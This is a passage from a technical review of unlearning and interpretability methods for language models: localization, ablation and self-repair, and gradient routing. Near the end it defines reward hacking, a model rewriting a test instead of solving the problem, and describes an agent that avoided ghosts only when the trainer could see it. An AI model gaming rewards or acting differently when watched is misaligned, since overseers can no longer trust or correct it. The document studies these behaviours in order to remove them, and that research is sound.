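Pruning assumes that the neurons a score identifies are the ones that store the knowledge. The best-known challenge to this kind of assumption came from work on editing facts. Researchers had located facts with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the words naming a subject so that the model can no longer recall the fact, then restores the original activation at one place at a time. If restoring a layer's activation brings back the right answer, the layer appears to hold the fact.

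Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared those results with how well an edit worked at each layer. The tracing results were no use in choosing which layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. The researchers also tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, and found that the tracing results were related to success for only one of them. Even for that one, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing result did.

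This doesn't prove that causal tracing finds the wrong place, because an edit can override a fact at a layer that doesn't store it. The location may not matter to someone who only wants a different answer, but it matters for removal, since an edit made elsewhere would leave the original fact in the weights.

Another problem is that the location can change during training, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They studied methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task and train only those parts. They looked for these parts in the form of circuits, which are sets of weight matrices and connections that change the model's output on a task when altered. They tracked circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B through ordinary fine-tuning, and found that important components changed substantially even on a task where the model already had more than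 85% accuracy. Attention components changed more than feed-forward ones.

Chen and colleagues then compared training 800 located components with training 800 random ones. On arithmetic in Mistral 7B, both did better than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. They suggest that the benefit came from training fewer parameters. A circuit taken from a fully fine-tuned model was a much better guide to which components to train, but finding it requires fully fine-tuning the model first.

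They ran the same comparison on unlearning, using biology questions from the WMDP benchmark and induction, the skill of continuing a pattern seen earlier in the text. Lower accuracy on the targeted task means more forgetting.

| Target | Components trained | Target accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Located | 26.4% | 45.7% |
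| Induction | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Located | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Localization helped more with biology, where it beat random selection by 2 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge and change more slowly. They call the success of localization on such tasks an "illusion of effectiveness", because it depends on the circuit happening to stay in the same place. Localization that stays accurate is still useful, whatever the reason, but it is more striking that even accurate localization improved so little on random selection.

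A single round of pruning largely avoids this problem because the researcher prunes before any further training. The problem returns when a developer fine-tunes the pruned model to repair the damage, which can also bring back the pruned concept in other neurons. Repeated pruning causes a similar problem even without training, because each cut changes the activations that later neurons receive, so the researcher needs to recalculate the scores.

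### Neurons with one job

For years, the main objection to pruning single neurons was that most of them seemed to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic (2023) called many neurons polysemantic for this reason and concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for understanding a network. If neurons were generally polysemantic, pruning one to remove a concept would damage other concepts more or less at random.

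Late in 2026, several researchers argued that this picture was too pessimistic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". It estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how much weight weak activations are given and on what counts as one job.

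Neurons in older models also seem easier to interpret than they used to. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The two counts use different tools and standards, and thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* against reading the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

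For pruning, what a neuron adds to the residual stream matters more than which inputs activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined these outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This makes it easier to identify a neuron's function and predict the accidental damage from pruning it.

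But one neuron can support two unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Pruning this neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also remove some of the model's support for the answer about the Gospel.

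Several neurons can also do the same job. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), DeepMind researchers had earlier found something similar in image classifiers, where deleting the neurons that responded to a single class, such as cats, made little difference to performance. Later layers can also partly compensate for a deletion, even when no other neuron was doing the job beforehand.

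In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) carried out a far larger ablation. For each piece of text, they silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. So a model relies mainly on a small minority of its neurons at any moment. But a neuron that is weak on one text may be strong on the next, so a developer can't assume that the weak neurons are safe to delete permanently. Another wording of a fact may also activate different neurons, so the few strong ones may not hold the only copy of it.

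Neuron-level analysis has been more successful at finding what hides knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared original models with public versions edited to forget cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods hid the knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that in 14 of the 23 edited models, the text of the correct answer was still the most probable option for most of the questions the original model got right.

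In the versions that did best on the standard test, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text than before the edit. Their output added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. The researchers could find these neurons by comparing each model with its original. A developer trying to delete a fact has no such comparison, unless training confines the fact to a known part of the network.

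## How later layers compensate for a deletion

When researchers ablate part of a language model, the output often changes less than that part's own contribution would suggest. Later parts of the network make up some of the loss by adding more to the answer or subtracting less from it. This compensation, also called self-repair, happens while the model processes a prompt, without any change to its weights.

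Researchers can work out what change to expect from a deletion because a model's output scores are almost sums. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a number proportional to its length, then multiplies the result by a matrix to give each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so if the divisor is fixed, each logit is a sum too. A component's share of that sum is its direct effect.

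Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the actual change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network made up 60% of the loss.

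### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across compensation while studying how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, predicts the last word of a sentence. In the sentence, Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives a drink to somebody, so the right answer is "Mary". The researchers measured success by the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56.

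Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Ablating a head here means replacing its output with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to copy but keeps the grammar. Ablating all three heads at once lowered the margin by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then searched the ablated model for heads that directly affected the margin, and called the eight strongest backup name movers. Four of these already closely resembled name movers before the ablation. The team also found two negative name movers, which lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, and speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

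In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise affected the margin, they ablated the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

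Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the network learns not to depend on any one part.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect alone should have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the layer's output.

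Later layers responded in two ways. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, increased the direct effect of attention layer 20. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the logit of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The feed-forward share increased with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 it was almost all of the response.

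McGrath and colleagues used a small model to show how different these two responses are. Let u be the information in the prompt, let x = u be one component's contribution, and let the output be y = x + f, where f comes from a later component. Two choices of f leave y unchanged when somebody sets x to zero:

- Erasure: f = −x, so y is 0 both before and after the ablation.
- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is u both before and after.

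The ablation does not change y in either case. With erasure, the output never contained the information, whereas with self-repair it still contains all of it after the ablation, because the later component has its own access to u.

### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation in ordinary text by ablating one attention head at a time in models from several families. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed compensation, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a head that had been helping even improved the prediction.

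Part of this compensation comes from normalisation. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the divisor falls from S to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation removes all of that effect and raises S/S′ to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale has offset 0.19 of the 0.5. This rescaling magnifies what remains without adding information about the answer. Rushing and Nanda saw the effect in isolation with a head that had no later component to respond to its loss. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

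Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that oppose the ablated head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In the final feed-forward layer of Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's lost direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, the neurons that did this varied by prompt.

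Attention heads can behave in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced only the input that the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small receive from the name movers. The negative name movers then attended almost equally to the two names, so they no longer selectively opposed the correct one.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation probably has no single explanation. They also speculated that the residual stream holds a provisional answer and that each layer corrects its remaining errors. If so, ablating the head that normally does a task leaves the signal that the task needs doing, and a later head can respond to it. As evidence, they reported that backup name movers began copying names when fed the residual stream that the name movers read. Some other types of head seemed to have no such backup.

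### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this happens because later components respond to the ablated part all the time, and an ablation only reveals that response. They tested this by varying the strength of a signal by degrees.

They gave four chat models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked whether each statement was true. The margin here is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict.

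Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner statement. The dose λ sets the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)·Δ, where m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 its activation is the midpoint, which is the same for both statements, so it no longer indicates which one the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has the partner statement's activation.

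An ablation that sets the neuron to some value v is therefore a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a dose of −1.5, which moves it past the "false" value of 1. The false statement gets a dose of +1.5, which pushes it further towards "false" than normal. The neuron no longer distinguishes the statements, so its information is gone. But the ablation has also biased the model towards answering "false" to both.

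Replacing the activation with its mean over a balanced dataset comes closer to the midpoint, but only on average. When a pair's two activations are close together, a small error in v produces a large dose. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, such doses reached 5.1 in size.

### Counterweights and relays

To measure a later component r, Ahmad and colleagues held the core at dose λ, swapped r's activation for the value it takes on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall, E, is r's contribution. It is positive if r supports the right answer and negative if r opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they found that it roughly follows a straight line:

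E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how much r's contribution depends on the core. If γ is positive, r is a relay, which passes the core's signal on; if it is negative, r is a counterweight, which works against that signal. The constant, own, is r's contribution at λ = 0, where the core is identical for both statements. If swapping r's activation still affects the margin there, r must be getting information about the statement from outside the core.

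One neuron in Mistral 7B has own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398. It contributes −0.79 in the normal model, −0.39 when the core's signal is removed and almost nothing when the signal is reversed. Its contribution changes steadily as the signal is reduced and then reversed, whereas a component that switched on in response to damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Someone who only ablated the core would see the neuron's opposition halve and might mistake this for a reaction to damage.

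Ahmad and colleagues chose components to test by searching the weights for those that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of the 81 components that came after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The total margin in the table is the margin on a true statement plus the margin on a false one.

| Model | Core neurons | Total margin, normal | Total margin, core reversed | Components tested | Counterweights | Relays |
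|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 22 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 23 | 11 | 8 |

The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how the components were chosen, so it may not hold for networks in general. The straight line is also an approximation. Fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, it explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model, but a slightly curved line predicted the responses there better. The test that 68 components passed was for a slope, not for straightness. The response levels off at doses beyond −1.

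Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights they checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It could not have produced the main result, because many counterweights switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it when the signal was strongly reversed, and rescaling by a positive number can't cause that switch. Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate of normalisation's effect is compatible with this, because deleting a signal tends to shorten the residual stream, but reversing it need not. Ahmad and colleagues advise anyone who deletes a component to keep controlling for normalisation.

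They also found that γ is related to the fixed weights. For each later component, they measured how well the vector the core writes to the residual stream aligns with the weights the component uses to read the stream. Better-aligned components tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the view that the coupling existed before the intervention. But the alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it correlates with a component's contribution in the normal model about as well as with γ.

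The evidence covers true-or-false verdicts in these four models and the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small. In that circuit, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose to two of the name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all with negative slopes. One of the negative name movers had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next head. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour was the release of a coupling already present in the normal model.

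A head with a negative slope can still support the answer. If own = 1 and γ = −0.5, for example, the head contributes 0.5 to the answer normally and 1 after the deletion. The backup name movers may be like this, since Gong and colleagues found that together they already contributed 0.57 before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out components that are inactive until an ablation switches them on. They conjecture that counterweights could explain why refusal or unlearned knowledge partly returns after some edits, but they haven't tested this.

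### Released opposition and independent routes

Suppose that in an invented model the core adds 6 to the margin. A counterweight that depends entirely on the core subtracts 2, and an independent route that doesn't use the core adds 3. At dose λ the margin is

6λ − 2λ + 3 = 3 + 4λ

The normal margin is 7. Deleting the core's signal also silences the counterweight, which leaves 3. The margin has therefore dropped by 4, although the core was contributing 6. Leaving out the counterweight or the independent route shows what each one does:

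| Parts of the model | Margin before | Margin after | Drop | Does the answer still reach the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 6 | 0 | 6 | No |
| Core and counterweight | 4 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Core and independent route | 9 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| All three | 7 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

When a later component stops counteracting the deleted one, the drop becomes smaller, but this preserves no information. An independent route preserves the information without affecting the size of the drop. A backup that grows after the deletion both reduces the drop and supplies the answer. A drop smaller than expected is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge survives, and a drop of the full expected size doesn't show that it is gone. The margin that remains after the deletion is more informative.

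The models that Ahmad and colleagues studied have independent routes to the output. When the core was reversed, it pushed all four models towards the wrong answer, but the total margin stayed positive in each, so the information behind the right answers must have reached the output another way. The two-neuron cores are a simpler example of the same problem, since deleting one neuron leaves the other carrying part of the signal.

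### Testing a deletion

Unlike recovery through further training, compensation appears the first time the model runs after the edit, using weights that were already there. It therefore can't count as a trained replacement, and a method that only deletes still satisfies the first of the three claims even if the model keeps giving the right answer. Compensation does cast doubt on the second claim, that the information is gone. Someone who ablates a single component may conclude from a small change that the component didn't matter, or from a large change that the knowledge is gone even though another route still carries it.

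Gong and colleagues devised a test for hidden backups. They ablate a set of components, then measure the effect of also ablating each remaining component. If a component's effect is larger than in the intact model, it is likely a backup. The test can reveal two components that do the same job, which scoring each component on its own misses.

On GPT-2 Small, this test ranked the eight known backup name movers well above the other heads, with an AUROC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best score based only on the intact model had an AUROC of 0.665. Holding the normalisation divisor fixed raised the test's AUROC to 0.983. Ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUROC of only about 0.40, so the test was responding to the loss of the name movers specifically, not to damage in general. Results on other mechanisms were weaker. The scores agreed with directly measured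 compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

To test for removal, the tester should rank the remaining components by their effect after the deletion, rather than by how much that effect grew. In the invented model, the independent route contributes 3 both before and after the deletion, so a growth score would miss it. The tester should then ablate the strongest component, measure again, and repeat until the model no longer favours the right answer. In the example, the second ablation takes the margin from 3 to 0. Concept scrubbing applies a similar idea to linear signals, one layer at a time.

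Such a search can miss things, because nobody can try every combination of components. Wang and colleagues checked their 26-head circuit by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, which should respond alike if the circuit is complete. The two matched closely for random sets of heads and for whole classes, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers picked heads one by one to widen the gap, they found sets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so even this closely studied circuit was missing something important.

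A final margin of zero doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the contributions of two components can cancel. If one adds 3 and another subtracts 3, and neither depends on the core, the output shows no preference, but a probe on either component could still read the answer. The Mistral neuron shows that an opposing component can hold such information. With the core's signal gone, it still contributed −0.39, using information about the statement from elsewhere.

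## Confining knowledge or behaviour to removable parts during training

Pruning requires developers to search a finished model for knowledge that may be spread across many neurons. Gradient routing avoids this search by controlling which data can update which parameters during training, so that chosen knowledge collects in a known part of the network. Developers then delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and later researchers have scaled it up and applied it to unwanted behaviour as well as knowledge.

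### Deciding where a network learns

After each training example, backpropagation works backwards from the prediction error L to find how each weight affected it, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If an internal value v feeds into later values u, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂v = Σᵤ (∂L/∂u)·(∂u/∂v)

Gradient routing multiplies each term in this sum by a number α, which the developer sets for that connection and that example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting α to 0 stops the error signal from travelling back through the connection. Whatever the value of α, the whole network still calculates the prediction in the usual way.

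Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code (here 32 numbers) and rebuilds the image. They routed handwritten digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and digits 5 to 9 to the other half, and penalised large values to make the halves specialise. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild digits 5 to 9, but its output for digits 0 to 4 was almost constant. This is a stronger test than a linear probe because the decoder is nonlinear.

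An autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 reconstructs the unseen digits 0 to 4 better than the routed autoencoder does, because its encoding still contains enough information to rebuild them. Routing therefore left less information about those digits than data filtering would have.

For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They added neurons to a 28-million-parameter model and trained it on children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. On selected words in those stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in certain layers, sometimes below zero. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. A negative learning rate pushes the original neurons to predict the forget data worse, so ERA with that setting trains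 against the knowledge as well as confining it to the added neurons.

When every forget story had a label, training on filtered data was the most robust method. When some labels were missing, ERA removed more than filtering, but the model performed somewhat worse on the other stories. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that, with half the labels, ERA raised the loss on forget stories by about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for filtering.

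A larger test shows how much ERA can depend on the fine-tuning that follows deletion. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so deletion alone did more harm to the material the model was meant to keep. The damage became selective for virology only after the model was fine-tuned on ordinary text.

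### Selective gradient masking

The method that Shilov and colleagues used to remove biology from a Wikipedia model is a stricter form of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons as forget parameters. All the other weights were retain parameters. SGTM then treats three kinds of data differently:

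| Data | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | All | Forget parameters only |
| Labelled as retain data | Retain parameters only, with forget parameters set to zero | Retain parameters only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero permanently.

In the Wikipedia experiment, an automatic classifier assigned each article a topic. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text and served as forget data. A random 10% of the rest served as retain data, and the remaining 90% counted as unlabelled. Any part of the network could therefore learn biology from an unlabelled article on medicine.

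Cloud and colleagues' version of gradient routing blocks the error signal at a neuron's activation. This protects the neuron's incoming weights, but its outgoing weights come after the block, so forget data can still change them. The block also alters the gradients for everything earlier in the network. SGTM instead computes all the gradients as usual and discards those for the retain parameters just before the update. On the Wikipedia task, the older version learned so inefficiently that its final model was roughly level with a model 20% of the way through training with a biology filter.

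Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two data filters. One left out articles labelled as biology, and the other also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the compute penalty, which is how much less training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | −10% | 7% | 95% |
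| Filter out biology and related subjects | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they spent the same amount of training on more general text. The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another. SGTM's penalty in neighbouring subjects was much higher, although lower than the stricter filter's.

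SGTM's model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to biology that the filters missed in articles on other subjects. The result also means that SGTM's model doesn't match one trained without the labelled articles, which would have learned more biology from the rest of Wikipedia. However, neither filtered model is the right comparison for judging whether SGTM removed biology altogether, because both were trained on some biology.

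Even before the deletion, the SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, which means it was only as good as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. The 99% penalty after the deletion therefore largely reflects knowledge the model had never learned. Letting biology articles update some shared weights, and reserving more neurons for them, lowered the penalty before the deletion to 30%, but also lowered the penalty after it to 88%.

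### Leakage

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled forget data teaches the parameters that remain. They call this leakage, and define it as

leakage = forget tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss / unlabelled forget tokens in training

In one experiment, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the forget data, and 20% of it (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After the removable part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any forget data the filter misses.

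Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, but the trend covers only models with 8 to 64 million parameters.

These figures may be too low, because Shilov and colleagues left out the correction for artificially improbable words that they used in their other experiments. Without the correction, the model appears worse at Spanish, so fewer Spanish tokens are enough to train a model that matches it.

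Leakage also measures only what helps a model predict Spanish, whereas Deeb and Roger's definition of removal requires that no trace remain in the weights. In this experiment, labelled Spanish text could update the vectors that represent individual tokens, and the deletion left those vectors in place, so the edited model still contained weights trained on Spanish.

Labelled data can also influence the retain parameters indirectly. Suppose a forget weight f becomes +1 or −1 depending on a fact in the labelled data, and the prediction on some unlabelled ordinary text is f + r, where r is a retain weight and the correct value is 0. Training on that text pulls r towards −f, so r can still hold a record of the fact after f is set to zero. Retain data pulls r back towards 0, because SGTM runs it with f switched off, but it may not erase the record completely. Measuring loss on the forget data could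 easily miss any remaining record.

### Absorption

According to Shilov and colleagues, SGTM works well despite missing labels because of absorption, the tendency of unlabelled examples of a domain to update mainly the parameters already specialised in it. Cloud and colleagues, who first proposed the idea, suggest that labelled data creates useful features in the reserved part of the network. These features also reduce the errors on related unlabelled examples, so training is less likely to create the same features in the rest of the network.

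A model with two weights shows how this could work. Let its prediction on Spanish text be f + r, where f is a forget weight, r is a retain weight and the correct value is 1. Labelled examples raise f to 0.9 and leave r at 0. Unlabelled examples then update both weights equally until their sum is 1, which gives f = 0.95 and r = 0.05. Deleting f leaves a prediction of 0.05. In a filtered model, which has only r and trains on the same unlabelled examples, r reaches 1.

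In that example the retain weight learned little because little error was left to correct. It can also receive a smaller share of each update, because plain gradient descent changes a neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to the neuron's activation. If a Spanish sentence gives a forget neuron an activation of 3 and a retain neuron an activation of 0.1, the forget neuron's outgoing weights change 30 times as much.

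Two results fit this account. When Cloud and colleagues routed the single token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed. They also tested DEMix, an older design in which each domain has its own module and only one module per layer runs at a time. When any labels were missing, deleting DEMix's forget module did not make the model worse at the forget stories. Absorption predicts this, because a module that doesn't run on an unlabelled example can't reduce the error on it.

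Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly by measuring gradients in a trained SGTM model with the masking switched off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English text did the opposite. But both languages produced gradients of similar size in the retain parameters, which fits poorly with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the gradients' direction matters as well as their size.

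*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes the reserved part as a path of least resistance if it is large enough to hold the knowledge. One commenter on the post expected the knowledge to spread anyway, because error signals that pass back through the reserved weights also train earlier layers. SGTM masks the retain parameters in every layer, which prevents this for labelled data but not for unlabelled data.

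### One module per domain

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several domains at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each domain beside the main feed-forward network, or core, in every layer. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, each other Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A company could then give a vetted laboratory the model with its virology module on and give everyone else the same model with the module off or deleted.

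On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always updates, but the core and the other shared weights update only with probability p_as. On general text, the shared weights always update, and a randomly chosen module is also active with probability p_cr.

Roland and colleagues measure performance by a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A forget score of 0.60 means the edited model is as good at the removed subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A lower score indicates better removal, but even a model that never saw the subject would score above 0, because general text also teaches it to predict much of the language in virology papers. The fair comparison is therefore with the score of a model trained on data from which the subject was filtered out.

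On a set of children's stories divided by topic, GRAM's forget score was 0.77 and filtering's was 0.78. This match depends on setting p_as to 0.3. With p_as at 0, labelled forget stories never updated the shared weights and the forget score was 0.69. At 1, the forget score was 0.89. Over the same range, the core score rose from 0.90 to 0.97. A developer can therefore tune GRAM to resemble a filtered model, but any p_as above 0 by design lets the forget data update weights that remain after deletion.

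The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and p_as = 0.5, so the shared weights learned from about half of the labelled batches in each restricted domain. The models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched five separately filtered models on general, retained and forgotten material, using a fifth of their combined training compute.

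A simpler method did too. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general data only, froze it, and then trained a separate low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each domain. Deleting an adapter returns exactly the frozen model, which never saw any of the restricted domains if the data was labelled correctly. This guarantee is stronger than GRAM's, but GRAM worked better when several domains were on at once. With all four modules on, GRAM's virology performance held steady, whereas combining the four adapters worsened performance in every category.

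GRAM also has an advantage when labels are missing. In an experiment with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels at random. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled text as general data. GRAM ran and updated the core and every module on that text, so the relevant module could still learn from it.

| Method, with half the labels | Forget score |
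|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.85 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.85 |

GRAM scored 0.96 on general data, compared with 0.99 for filtering, so general damage is unlikely to explain the gap. Roland and colleagues attribute the gap to absorption but didn't test that explanation directly. Real labelling errors are rarely random. For example, a classifier might miss every virology paper written in an unusual style, and the module might then absorb less from those papers.

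GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its score for retained virology knowledge jumped at 5 billion parameters, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined gradients across batches. Forget scores fell for every method as the models grew, but Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work that larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. They add that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied it to production models.

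### Penalising a behaviour or deleting it

Routing can also confine a behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model tries various responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as rewriting a test instead of solving the problem. A common remedy is to reduce the reward for responses that a monitor flags as hacks.

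Cloud and colleagues had already compared penalties with routing in a small grid world. The agent was supposed to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the trainer could see which one it reached in only some episodes. An agent trained with penalties learned to avoid ghosts when the trainer could see them and to walk to nearby ones otherwise. Routing trained the two behaviours into separate modules, and using only the diamond module worked as well with 5% of episodes visible as the other methods did with 30%.

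Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, made the same comparison with language models. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), freezes an existing model and adds two sets of neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The model answers prompts with both adapters on and receives the ordinary reward, with no penalty.
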